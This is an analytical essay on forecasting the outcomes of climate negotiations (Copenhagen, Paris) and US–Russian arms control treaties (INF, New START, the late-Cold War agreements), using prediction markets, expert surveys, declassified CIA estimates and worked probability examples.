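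The Copenhagen Accord, which President Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa worked out on the last day, also fell short of this reduced plan. The table compares the accord with the proposal Rasmussen (2009) described to the leaders in Singapore in *Address by Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen at the Climate Session*.

| | Rasmussen's plan, 15 November | Copenhagen Accord, 18 December |
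|---|---|---|
| Length | 5–8 pages, plus annexes | About three pages, plus blank annexes |
| Limit on warming | 2°C | 2°C |
| National commitments | Negotiated and listed in annexes | Countries to submit their own by the end of January |
| Deadline for a binding treaty | To be set in Copenhagen | None |
| Approval | By the whole conference | Conference only "took note" after several countries objected |

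Rasmussen had told the leaders that a strong agreement was "absolutely doable". As the host, he could hardly have said otherwise, so this was another public position and weak evidence of what he expected.

After 15 November, predicting that Copenhagen wouldn't produce a binding treaty took little skill, because the host was no longer seeking one. Levi's August forecast is better evidence of foresight. Frans Stokman, a Dutch researcher who models negotiations, made a more specific forecast of a weak, voluntary agreement with slightly deeper pledges and a limited fund for adapting to climate change, according to Climate Home News' *'Predictioneers' forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory*. That was close to the result, but journalists are more likely to recall a six-year-old forecast if it came true.

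### Betting on the conference

Intrade had offered contracts on the Copenhagen talks since December 2007. One paid $10 if, by December 2009, the talks produced an agreement requiring American emissions to be 10% below their 1990 level, according to VoxEU's *Climate change negotiations PLC?* Hardly anyone traded these contracts, so they can't show what well-informed people expected two years ahead.

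Betz, Cludius and Twomey (2011), in *The Copenhagen Prediction Market (COPPM)*, describe a play-money market that they ran during the conference itself. It covered 17 questions, including national emissions targets and the deadline for a binding agreement. Participation was low, with only 34 people trading on the deadline question. When trading closed, the most expensive answer was correct on eight questions and wrong on seven. (The researchers left one of the others undecided and settled the last by lottery.)

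The questions had between two and five possible answers, so someone choosing at random would have got about four of the 15 right. The traders did better, but they could trade until officials read out the final statement, and several governments had announced their targets before the conference. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how well they could have forecast the talks even a month earlier.

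Some of the traders' mistakes had more to do with how the questions were set up than with the negotiations. For the long-term limit on warming, traders favoured an answer labelled "LONG2-450", which meant 2°C or more. People could easily mistake it for the well-known 2°C target, which the market counted as below 2°C. Traders also expected rich countries to promise poorer ones $10–14 billion a year. The Accord promised a sum "approaching" $30 billion over three years, so the correct answer was less than $10 billion a year.

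A committee of experts had to settle 13 of the 17 questions. Betz, Cludius and Twomey (2014), in *Designing prediction markets for international negotiations*, conclude that such markets need a reliable way to define the outcome, because the final texts of climate conferences are often ambiguous. Even the question "Will the conference reach an agreement?" would have been hard to resolve, since the Copenhagen Accord existed but the conference hadn't adopted it.

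### What was known before Paris

Much of the Paris Agreement was public before the conference opened. Each country would choose its own emissions target and submit it as a pledge, and more than 180 had already done so, according to *Implication of Paris Agreement in the context of long-term climate mitigation goals*. By December 2015, a forecaster could look up what most governments were offering.

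The agreement's limited legal force was also fairly clear beforehand, although governments described it in opposite ways. In November 2015, the US secretary of state, John Kerry, said it was "definitively not going to be a treaty", while President Hollande of France said that an agreement would have to be binding. Both could claim success with the result. International lawyers regard it as a treaty, and it obliges countries to submit pledges and report on them, but not to meet their targets. On the last day, American officials objected to a clause saying that developed countries "shall" cut emissions across their economies, and the organisers changed the word to "should".

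It was less certain whether governments would reach any agreement. Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2016) recall in *Predicting Paris* that there was "considerable uncertainty" before the Paris summit because of the failure in Copenhagen. Governments were still divided over money and over how much to expect of developing countries. A forecaster could reasonably have given a deal a high probability, but near-certainty would have been hard to justify.

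The same study is a rare test of game-theory models whose forecasts preceded the event. Sprinz and colleagues compared an expert survey with two simulation models, including one of Bueno de Mesquita's, and checked the predictions against the text that governments adopted. The experts' combined prediction was significantly more accurate than their individual predictions. The researchers found no significant difference between the two models, but all the predictions were about one conference, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

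The aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C was harder to foresee. Small island states had demanded it for years, and the Copenhagen Accord included a promise to consider it by 2015, but the official limit was still 2°C. In Paris, governments agreed to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to "pursue efforts" towards 1.5°C. No country had to change its pledge to accept this wording. A forecaster who looked only at the pledges, which were too weak even for 2°C, would have had little reason to expect a stricter aim.

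### Easier to predict, less informative

Organisers can make an agreement more likely by fitting its content to what governments will accept. Rasmussen described this approach in Singapore when he said he wanted "a framework that will allow everybody to commit". Under consensus rules, about 190 governments each have something close to a veto. The chair can sometimes ignore a lone objector, but a text that would be costly for many countries is unlikely to pass. Letting each country write its own pledge removes most of its reasons to refuse.

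A flexible agreement is weaker evidence of what governments will do than a strict treaty. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the main emitters are willing to make deep cuts. Suppose also that they would sign a strict treaty 60% of the time if they are willing and 2% of the time if they aren't, and a flexible agreement 98% of the time if they are willing and 90% if they aren't.

| | Strict treaty | Flexible agreement |
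|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments sign | 19% | 92% |
| Expected Brier score of that forecast | 0.156 | 0.070 |
| Chance of deep cuts before signing | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of deep cuts after signing | 93% | 32% |

A forecaster scores much better when predicting whether the flexible agreement will be signed, but its signing hardly changes the chance of deep emissions cuts. Anyone who cares about emissions would learn more from a question about whether countries will meet their targets.

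Whether countries will keep their pledges is also hard to forecast, partly because they can make the pledges vague. Torstad and Wiborg (2023) note that many countries omit technical details and leave their plans open to interpretation. If a government doesn't say which year or which gases its target refers to, forecasters may later be unable to agree on whether it met the target.

### Asking the negotiators

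Most surveys of climate negotiators haven't asked them to forecast an agreement. Tavoni (2018), in *Climate negotiations*, surveyed about 100 people at and after the 2013 conference in Warsaw, around half of them negotiators or UN staff, and asked among other things how bad climate change would be. He also reviews a survey of 500 delegates and observers in Copenhagen, in which voluntary contributions were the least popular principle for dividing emissions cuts, yet both the Copenhagen Accord and the Paris Agreement relied on them. Negotiators' stated preferences are evidently a poor predictor of what their governments will accept.

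*Climate negotiators' and scientists' assessments of the climate negotiations* (Dannenberg, Zitzelsberger and Tavoni, 2017) reports another survey. In the months before the Paris conference, the researchers contacted about 10,000 people who had attended climate conferences as national delegates or had worked on reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate science body. They received 656 usable responses from more than 130 countries. Only 5% of the delegates responded, compared with 22% of the IPCC group.

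More than 70% of the experts surveyed had little or no confidence that most countries would meet their pledges, according to Universität Kassel's *Studie* (2017). The survey didn't cover how likely a deal was, so it doesn't show whether they expected the Paris Agreement. Their doubts about the pledges can't be fully checked yet, because many of the pledges set targets for 2030.

Dannenberg and colleagues also found that people who had attended more conferences as delegates were more optimistic, mainly when the questions were vague. Each additional conference raised the chance of a favourable view of the Kyoto Protocol by about nine percentage points. It added only two points to the chance of being confident that countries would keep their Paris pledges. Frequent delegates were slightly more pessimistic than others about whether the pledges were enough to limit warming to 2°C. Frequent delegates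 may know more, but they also have more reason to think well of their own work, and they can choose flattering criteria when a question is vague.

Pessimists also seem to leave the process. Among people who had been delegates two or three times, those who attended the latest conferences were 21 percentage points more likely than earlier delegates to trust that countries would keep their pledges. A poll of current negotiators may therefore overstate how likely countries are to keep their pledges, because the disappointed negotiators have left.

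David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg conducted a larger survey between September 2020 and January 2021, with 829 negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries. About 47% of the people they reached responded. The experts rated how ambitious countries' pledges were, given their economic strength, and how likely countries were to keep them. Europe came first on both measures, while the United States and Brazil came last on credibility, according to UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?*

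Experts rated the countries with the boldest pledges as also the most likely to keep them. This is evidence against a simple trade-off in which governments keep only easy promises. However, the same people rated both ambition and credibility, so a good general opinion of a government could have raised both ratings. When the researchers instead measured ambition by what scientists thought each country must do to limit warming to 1.5°C, bolder pledges were less credible.

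Negotiators were more confident than scientists about their own countries' pledges, but the two groups mostly agreed about other countries. Negotiators may know their own governments better, or they may rate them higher out of loyalty. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but comparing the ratings with later emissions could.

The low rating for the United States has held up so far. The country had pledged to cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and in 2024 they were only about 20% below it. Lumkowsky said in Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* that the rating was partly due to the survey taking place during Donald Trump's presidency and might have been higher under Joe Biden.

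### When expectations affect the outcome

Forecasts can also influence the negotiations they describe. Suppose two governments will each offer deep cuts only if they think there is at least a 60% chance that the other will. If both believe a forecast of 80%, both will make the offer, but if both believe a forecast of 20%, neither will. Either forecast would appear to have been right, and nobody could tell from its record that the opposite forecast could also have come true.

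Something like this may have happened in 2009. Senior Labour politicians in Britain feared that the Singapore announcement would take away the momentum for a detailed agreement. The announcement can't have been the main reason Copenhagen produced no treaty, since Levi and others had seen the problem months earlier, but it could still have weakened the Accord by leading governments to think a less ambitious deal would be enough.

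Dannenberg and colleagues expect negotiators to put less effort into an approach they don't believe in. The early pledges before Paris may therefore have helped, because each government could see that most others were taking part before it had to agree to anything.

### In force within a year

Governments had planned for the Paris Agreement to take effect in 2020, according to *Climate change and health*. It entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after they adopted it. The Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years, so a forecaster who used Kyoto as the reference class would have been far too pessimistic.

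To enter into force, the Paris Agreement needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of global emissions. China and the United States, with about 38% between them, joined on the same day in September 2016. The European Union and India followed within about a month. Many governments wanted the agreement in force before the American election that November because Donald Trump had promised to pull out.

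The Paris Agreement's weak obligations had made a deal likely, and they also made it quick to approve. President Obama could join without Senate approval, as he had with the Iran nuclear deal. A forecaster who knew in 2015 that the agreement would have limited legal force had some reason to expect it to be approved faster than the Kyoto Protocol, although the timing still depended on a few large emitters.

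Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave. Under the agreement's rules, no country could give notice until three years after entry into force, and the notice took another year to take effect. The earliest exit date was therefore 4 November 2020, which is when the United States left. A forecast of an announcement in 2017 and a forecast of a legal exit before 2020 would have had opposite results, even though both were about "withdrawal". (Leaving the underlying UN climate convention would have been faster.)

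Biden had promised to rejoin the Paris Agreement and began the process on his first day in office, in January 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back, in January 2025. The agreement's three-year restriction on withdrawal no longer applied, so this exit took effect in January 2026. Once the election results were known, these moves were easy to forecast, because each president had said what he would do and could do it alone. Forecasting in 2021 whether the United States would still be a party in 2027 required forecasting the 2024 election first.

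The Paris Agreement requires countries to submit a new pledge every five years. Victor told UC San Diego that nearly all countries had updated their pledges in 2021 and made them more ambitious. The next round was due in February 2025, but only 24 parties had submitted updated pledges by 25 June, according to LSE. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that governments would keep making pledges but misjudged when they would submit them.

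Most IPCC authors surveyed for *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* thought the world was unlikely to meet the Paris temperature targets. Respondents tended to assume their own view was typical, whether they expected more or less warming than their colleagues. A single climate expert's account of what the field expects may therefore mostly reflect that expert's own forecast.

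## Forecasting the end of US–Russian arms control treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It had no end date, and as with the Paris Agreement, a country stayed in until it gave notice and withdrew. Under Article 15, withdrawal took effect six months after notice, according to the American Society of International Law. New START, by contrast, would expire on 5 February 2021 unless both governments acted to extend it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Count-Down Begins For No-Brainer* (2020) warned a year ahead.

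### What happens if nobody acts

A forecaster who expects nothing to change should therefore predict survival for the INF Treaty and expiry for New START. Suppose each government has a 70% chance of wanting to keep a treaty, a 10% chance of wanting to end it and a 20% chance of failing to decide in time, independently of the other. A treaty like INF then has an 81% chance of surviving, because it survives if neither government wants to end it. A treaty like New START has a 49% chance, because both governments must act to keep it.

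A treaty's default outcome can also change. Once a government had given notice under the INF Treaty, the treaty would end in six months unless that government changed its mind. New START's expiry became harder to avoid after 2021, because the two governments had used the full five-year extension the treaty allowed. To keep limits after February 2026, they would have needed some new agreement.

### Leaving the INF Treaty

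The United States had accused Russia for years of developing a forbidden missile, so the INF Treaty was plainly in trouble before it ended. RANE's *Farewell to an Arms Treaty* (2017) described what Russia could gain by leaving, including missiles that could threaten NATO air bases across Europe. *US-Russian arms treaty is at risk but not dead*, written before the withdrawal, said that other disputes might draw attention away from the treaty. In December 2017, the Trump administration finished a review of the treaty and decided to put diplomatic, military and economic pressure on Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

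A base rate also implied a low probability of withdrawal. By January 2018, the INF Treaty, New START, START I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had been in force for about 82 years in total. One of them had ended by withdrawal, when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, which gives a rate of a little over 1% a year. The missile dispute was a good reason to forecast a higher probability, but not obviously one above, say, 10%.

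Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 October 2018, will either Russia or the United States announce* (2018) covered suspension of and withdrawal from the INF Treaty. It attracted 639 forecasters and closed as No with a final forecast of 1.5%. Less than three weeks later, on 20 October, Trump announced that he would terminate the treaty. *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* (Reif, 2018) called the decision sudden.

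The crowd's closing forecast of 1.5% was accurate for its deadline, but it is poor evidence of what the crowd thought in January. Forecasters might have had better warning from watching who was advising Trump. John Bolton, his national security adviser from April 2018, opposed arms control treaties with Russia.

The later steps were much easier to forecast. In December, the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and the United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. The White House said the withdrawal would be complete in six months unless Russia destroyed the missiles. Russia denied that it was violating the treaty, and Carnegie Endowment (2018) had judged that the Trump administration wasn't interested in renegotiating. The United States left on schedule on 2 August.

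Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2019) gives a forecast from the week after the notice. Superforecasters saw a 91.7% chance that formal US–Russian arms control talks would *not* begin before October. They thought it increasingly unlikely that Trump had announced the withdrawal to start a negotiation, partly because of Bolton. No formal talks began by the deadline. On the same question, Good Judgment Open's *Will formal negotiations between Russia and the United States* (2018), the public crowd's final forecast was a 1% chance of talks, but the crowd could update its forecast until the last day.

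Forecasters did worse a year later. Good Judgment Open asked in March 2020 whether formal talks would begin before October. The question closed as Yes on 22 June with a final forecast of only 40%. Bolton had left the White House by then, and New START was within months of expiring.

### How the 2020 election changed the odds

Russia wanted to extend New START, so most of the doubt was about whether Washington would agree. The October 2020 paper *New START* (Diakov, Neuneck and Rusten, 2020) reported that the Trump administration would accept a short extension if Russia froze its whole stockpile of warheads, with verification measures that the administration had not specified. Joe Biden had said during his campaign that he would pursue an extension.

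Metaculus' *Will the New START nuclear arms control agreement be extended or replaced* (2020) was open from 10 August to 29 November and gave a 70% chance. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gave Biden a two-thirds chance of winning the election, and gave an extension a 95% chance if he won and a 20% chance if Trump did. That forecaster would have been at 70% before the election and should have moved to 95% after Biden won. The 70% would therefore have been reasonable in August but too low in late November. Metaculus gives only one figure, so we can't tell whether its forecasters reacted to the result.

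The question also asked for a single probability instead of one conditional on each candidate winning. Metaculus has used conditional questions elsewhere. On one that it listed in 2025, forecasters gave a 3% chance of a US–Russian nuclear exchange by 2035 if nobody renewed or replaced New START after February 2026. Two conditional questions in 2020, one for each candidate winning, would have shown how much forecasters thought the election mattered.

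Officials and specialists did say that the extension depended on the election, but the clearest examples come from after the vote. The Arms Control Association's *New START Deal to Wait for Biden* reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on 12 November 2020 that the extension would have to wait until the American election was resolved. The association concluded that the treaty's fate probably rested with Biden and Russia. This was correct and useful, but by then nobody had to forecast the election. Both candidates' positions were known in October, so a forecaster could have said the same thing then.

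The extension remained uncertain after Biden's victory. He would have only 16 days between taking office and the treaty's expiry, and his advisers were still debating how long the extension should be. Trump's envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said that any future deal that didn't cap all warheads would be "an abject failure", according to the Arms Control Association's *Fate of New START Hinges on Biden*. But Billingslea was about to leave office, so his opposition mattered much less than it had a month earlier.

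The Biden administration completed the extension of New START on 3 February 2021, for the full five years (Tandon 2021, *U.S. Extends New START Nuclear Treaty With Russia as Rifts Rise*). Relations with Russia were bad that January, which might have led a forecaster to doubt the extension, but Good Morning America reported that Biden's press secretary argued an extension made *more* sense when the relationship was adversarial. Metaculus had already resolved its question as Yes on 27 January. The forecast on GJ Open's January question finished at 100%, but that question opened after the election had made the outcome much easier to predict.

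### A suspension and an expiry

One expert quoted by Russia Matters thought the 2021 extension of New START would keep the nuclear side of US–Russian relations contained until 2026. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. This ended inspections and data exchanges, but Russia said it would continue to observe the numerical limits. If it did so, the expert was right about the number of warheads but wrong about verification.

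Metaculus' *Will Russia withdraw from the New START arms control treaty* opened a week after the invasion of Ukraine. Its final forecast of a withdrawal before 2023 was 1%, from 255 people, and it resolved No. Over the life of the question, the community scored about as well as a constant forecast of 11%, so its earlier forecasts had been higher. Seven weeks after the deadline, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in the treaty. The question might have resolved No even with a later deadline, because it asked about withdrawal and Russia formally stayed in the treaty. Good Judgment Open's older questions about the treaties also covered suspension, but the one about Russia and New START closed at the end of 2017, with a final forecast of 0% (Good Judgment Open).

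Wording also limits what can be learned from Metaculus' *Will the Trump administration attempt to withdraw from key international arms control* (2025), which stood at 25% in September 2025. Trump could end New START by letting it expire, without withdrawing from it.

Putin had proposed keeping New START's limits for another year, and two days before the treaty expired Washington still had not formally responded. "The lack of an answer is also an answer," said Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, in Japan Today's *Russia is ready for new world with no nuclear arms limits*. Silence was more informative here than it would have been with the INF Treaty, because New START would expire if neither side acted, while the INF Treaty would have stayed in force.

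### After 5 February 2026

Three accounts of what replaced the treaty appeared within a week. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Russia's foreign ministry had said that Russia no longer considered itself bound. On 11 February, Lavrov told parliament that Russia's moratorium remained in effect as long as the United States did not exceed the old limits. *Russia says will stick to nuclear weapons limits if US does* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) describes his statement as backtracking.

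Lavrov's statement is the best evidence of an informal limit, but it committed only Russia. Trump called New START "a poorly negotiated agreement" and wanted a replacement that included China, according to *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* (Höller, 2026). Inspections had ended, so neither government could easily check what the other was doing. The two countries agreed to restore high-level military communications, CBS News reported, but those are not arms control talks.

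Any handshake deal there may have been had no visible results. Six months after the expiry, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026) that there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in proposing anything new. In October, Kommersant wrote that the two countries had no tacit understandings on arms control either. Some Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war remained in force, but they don't limit arsenals.

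Russian officials made statements that autumn that could support different forecasts. The Kremlin's spokesman called talks "long overdue" on 28 September, according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). Three weeks later, Ryabkov told RIA Novosti that he saw no preconditions for resuming them. Both statements can be true, since a government can want talks without expecting them to happen.

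On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. It sets no limits or timetable and does not mention a treaty. The next day, Ryabkov said there were no grounds for saying that a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well, but that the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer (Kommersant). By early December 2026, Russia had made a conditional promise, but negotiations on a successor treaty had not begun.

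Russia's promise could still last for some time. After the INF Treaty ended, Moscow said it would not deploy the missiles it had banned if the United States kept its own out of range. *New Missile Crisis or No Real Change?* (Tenisheva, 2025) reports that Moscow did not abandon this moratorium until August 2025, six years later. This is only one case, and it led to deployment plans rather than a new treaty.

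### Forecasts of a successor

The best available market forecast is the Polymarket contract on a US–Russian nuclear deal by the end of 2026, which stood at 5% in August. If traders had kept the same estimate of the chance of a deal on any given day, the price would have fallen to about 1% by early December because less time remained. The Shenzhen declaration should not affect how the contract resolves, because its rules exclude talks.

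Manifold's *Will the US and Russia start a new nuclear arms race* gave a 30% chance of an arms race before 2028, though only about 20 traders had taken part. The question requires a sustained increase by both countries, so the remaining 70% is not the chance of restraint and includes outcomes with neither an arms race nor a treaty.

In the longer term, the forecast depends on whether China has to sign. Washington wants China included, and if China joins, Moscow wants Britain and France included too. Beijing refuses, and Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* argues that this is more than a bargaining position. China has about 600 warheads, against 3,700 in the United States and 4,400 in Russia, so a freeze would lock in its disadvantage. It also relies on secrecy to protect its small arsenal from a first strike, and inspections would help an attacker find targets. If that is right,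 there may be no limits that all three would accept, and an estimate of the chance of a treaty within ten years based on the US–Russian record would be far too high.

A smaller agreement seems more likely than a successor to New START. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China agree to notify each other of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China voluntarily notified other countries of tests in 2024 and 2026. The paper also mentions a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach anyway. A question about "a nuclear agreement" could resolve Yes on a launch notification agreement alone, so it would need a much higher probability than a question about a successor to New START.

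The declaration itself should raise either probability only slightly. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had used the same wording about nuclear war in January 2022, and Russia suspended New START thirteen months later.

### Is collapse easier to forecast than renewal?

| Question | Published forecast | Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either country announces it is suspending or leaving INF before October 2018 | 1.5% | No | 0.0002 |
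| Russia withdraws from New START before 2023 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Formal talks begin before October 2020 | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| New START extended or replaced by 5 February 2021 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |

Recall on collapse can't be calculated because neither of the collapse questions was open when a collapse happened. Forecasters got nearly perfect scores on these questions, far better than on talks and renewal, for saying that the treaties would survive until dates that turned out to be 19 days and seven weeks before the bad news. The scores are also hard to compare because the low forecasts were taken when their questions closed, while the 70% forecast may have been made months before its question's deadline.

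The default forecast for the INF Treaty, that it would stay in force, would have been right every year for three decades and then wrong once. US–Russian limits on strategic weapons have reached four expiry dates, in 1977, 2009, 2021 and 2026, and the governments formally extended them only in 2021. In 1977, though, both sides said they would keep observing the expired SALT I limits, and in 2009 they were four months from signing New START. A forecaster who predicted expiry each time would have been right about the law in three of the four cases, but wrong in at least one of those three about whether the limits would continue in practice.

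Four expiry dates and one withdrawal from the INF Treaty are too few to tell whether people forecast collapse better than renewal. The questions also overlap and concern the same two states, and Trump was president for both the withdrawal and the final expiry.

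## Agreements that came sooner than expected

Forecasters who expect nothing to change will sometimes miss an agreement. Between December 1987 and October 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, joined 20 other states in a treaty on conventional forces in Europe (CFE), signed START I and announced matching cuts in short-range nuclear weapons. Few people would have predicted this in the early 1980s.

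Some of these agreements took years. The INF Treaty took six years from the first talks to signature, and START I took nine. In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev hoped to sign START in the first half of 1988, so by their own timetable it came three years late. Others were faster. The CFE Treaty took only 20 months, and in autumn 1991 Gorbachev took eight days to answer President Bush's nuclear cuts with his own. The terms surprised people at least as much as the timing, because the Soviet Union gave up far more weapons than the West did.

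### The zero option

On 18 November 1981, President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of 572 American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of similar range. According to Time, Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who had fought an earlier arms control treaty, pushed for this "zero option" within the administration.

Many people thought the offer was made to be refused. A speaker in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), an oral history of American diplomacy, recalled that it seemed "impossible and ridiculous" because the Soviet Union would be trading weapons it had for weapons the United States had not yet deployed. Some of Reagan's advisers valued the offer as propaganda. History News Network quotes Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, as saying that the best way to defend the deployments in public was to be willing to give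 them up. But the same article quotes a claim that the offer also served one of the administration's primary objectives, so it could have been both propaganda and sincere.

For a forecaster, the deadline matters more than the motive behind an offer. Moscow immediately rejected Reagan's 1981 zero option and left the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* concludes that the experts who called the offer unrealistic were wrong. The Soviet Union did agree to it in 1987, but anyone who forecast in 1981 that it would refuse was right for about five years.

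After coming to power in March 1985, Gorbachev at first insisted that any deal also restrict the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme. According to the State Department's *Milestones*, he suggested at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 that he might accept a separate INF treaty, which revived the zero option. Reagan could hardly have refused it, since he had proposed it himself. A forecaster shouldn't dismiss an offer just because it seems insincere, since the other side may later find a reason to accept it.

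Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, write that few people in 1981 would have predicted the treaty's result. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

### What US intelligence expected

Recollections like these come from people who already know the outcome. Declassified US intelligence estimates, which combine the judgements of several agencies, are better evidence of what informed people expected at the time.

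In January 1987, Robert Gates sent the White House a paper on eliminating ballistic missiles (*Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates*). According to the paper, Soviet military planners put the chance of arms control eliminating "whole classes of weapons" at practically zero. The INF Treaty eliminated one such class that December. The near-zero estimate was a guess about Soviet opinion, not the paper's own forecast. The paper's main judgement, that Moscow was highly unlikely to give up all its ballistic missiles, was correct.

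The CIA's *Whither Gorbachev* (1987), completed a month before the INF Treaty was signed, assessed how far Soviet reform would go in the 1990s. It rated a modest "rejuvenation" of the existing system as most likely and gave deeper reform less than one chance in three. It rated major changes in arms control as less likely under rejuvenation. The INF Treaty was almost finished by then, so this was a forecast about later agreements, and it was too cautious.

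Analysts did better when Moscow had already made a decision. In March 1988, the CIA's *USSR* (1988) gave less than a one-in-five chance that Soviet leaders would delay or reverse their withdrawal from Afghanistan. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989. The analysts also expected the Afghan government to fall soon after the withdrawal, but it survived for three years.

The clearest miss was on conventional forces. In November 1988, before the talks on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) opened, the CIA's *Soviet Policy During the Next Phase of Arms Control in Europe* predicted that the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would not accept the equal limits NATO wanted. Those limits would have required the Pact to give up about 25,000 tanks and NATO about 900. The paper also said that a deal could take years and might not be possible at all.

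There was reason for caution, because earlier talks on reducing forces in central Europe had begun in 1973 and ended in February 1989 without an agreement. But when the new talks opened in March 1989, the Soviet Union itself proposed equal limits. Communist governments in Eastern Europe didn't begin to fall until months later, so the revolutions of that autumn don't excuse the forecast. The final treaty allowed each side 20,000 tanks. The vaguer warning that a deal "could take years" can't be scored, because the treaty came two years after the estimate.

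Three weeks after the November estimate, Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would unilaterally cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops, according to the introduction to the CIA's *Soviet Policy Towards the West*. The analysts had seen that withdrawing some troops from Eastern Europe would help him politically, but they had too little evidence to predict whether or when he would do it.

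By April 1989, the analysts were much better at forecasting strategic arms talks. In an estimate that month, the CIA expected Gorbachev to make further concessions to get a START agreement, such as weakening the link between START and missile defence and dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar, which Washington considered a treaty violation. The Soviet government made both concessions in September. But in the same estimate, the CIA predicted that talks on conventional forces would be long and that Moscow would not support serious steps towards German reunification, which happened within 18 months.

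The nuclear cuts of autumn 1991 are harder to compare with a forecast, because the two sides made them without negotiating a treaty. CIA analysts estimated afterwards that Gorbachev's unilateral pledges would destroy or put into central storage almost 75% of Soviet tactical warheads. They attributed his quick reply partly to concern about the security of warheads outside Russia. A question about a new arms control treaty that autumn would have resolved No, despite one of the largest nuclear reductions ever announced.

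### A new leader, a weak economy or bad theories?

Bohlen and colleagues give six reasons for the success of the INF talks. Some were already present when the talks failed in 1983, so they can't explain why the talks later succeeded. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union had large strategic arsenals throughout, which made it easier to give up shorter-range missiles. By 1987, however, American missiles were in Europe, the Soviet Union was willing to accept intrusive inspections, and Gorbachev was in power.

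Gorbachev's changed aims fit the timing best. A forecaster in 1981 could have been fairly sure that the ailing Leonid Brezhnev would not lead the Soviet Union in 1987, but not that his eventual successor would want to reduce the military competition. Douglas MacEachin recalls in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* that even shortly before Gorbachev took over, the US Embassy thought the Moscow party chief, Viktor Grishin, was the leading contender.

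Economic strain is a weaker explanation for the timing. In 1979, CIA director Stansfield Turner told Congress that slow growth could squeeze Soviet resources by the mid-1980s until "something has to give". But the economy was already struggling when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that year and when it left the INF talks in 1983. According to the April 1989 estimate, Soviet military procurement grew about 3 to 4% a year during Gorbachev's first four years, and tank production in 1988 was the highest since the Second World War.

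The economy was probably a stronger reason for Gorbachev to cut conventional forces than nuclear weapons. CIA analysts thought he wanted strategic arms cuts mainly for military and political reasons. Conventional forces were much more expensive, and he couldn't move enough money to civilian uses without cutting them. Leaving Afghanistan, carrying out the INF Treaty and making the cuts he had announced at the UN would together save only about 6% of annual defence spending.

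In 1992, the historian John Lewis Gaddis argued that theories of international relations had failed to forecast the end of the Cold War, even though they claimed to be scientific. Michael Cox's *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?* puts more of the blame on how Western specialists understood the Soviet system. *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, from International Affairs at LSE, reads Cox's argument as blaming poor information rather than poor theory, and names the sociologist Randall Collins as one of the few who came close.

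Neither failure is needed to explain why people didn't expect the INF Treaty. It came two years before the Berlin Wall fell, and the superpowers had signed SALT I in 1972 while remaining rivals. Assuming continuity contributed more to the error in the CFE forecast, because analysts expected Moscow to keep defending a military advantage that Gorbachev was prepared to give up.

### Was reporting decline the same as forecasting agreements?

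After the Soviet Union broke up, critics accused the CIA of missing the country's decline. MacEachin, who directed the agency's Soviet analysis from 1984 to 1989, replied with excerpts from 36 documents describing a failing economy and growing unrest. Bruce Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson defended the agencies on similar grounds in *The CIA Vindicated*, published in The National Interest. MacEachin was defending his own office, but the documents do show that the CIA reported the decline. He accepts that the CIA didn't forecast the timing or form of the breakup.

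A forecaster who foresaw Soviet economic decline could still have thought a treaty unlikely. Soviet leaders could have carried on without major changes, cut consumption, reduced aid to their allies or shrunk their forces without negotiating. Suppose a forecaster in 1981 gave a 70% chance that the economy would keep deteriorating, a 50% chance that Soviet leaders would then try to limit the arms race, a 50% chance that, if so, they would do it by negotiation, and a 50% chance that the United States would then agree to terms. The chance of an agreement by this route would be about 9%. Being certain of the economic decline would raise it only to 12.5%.

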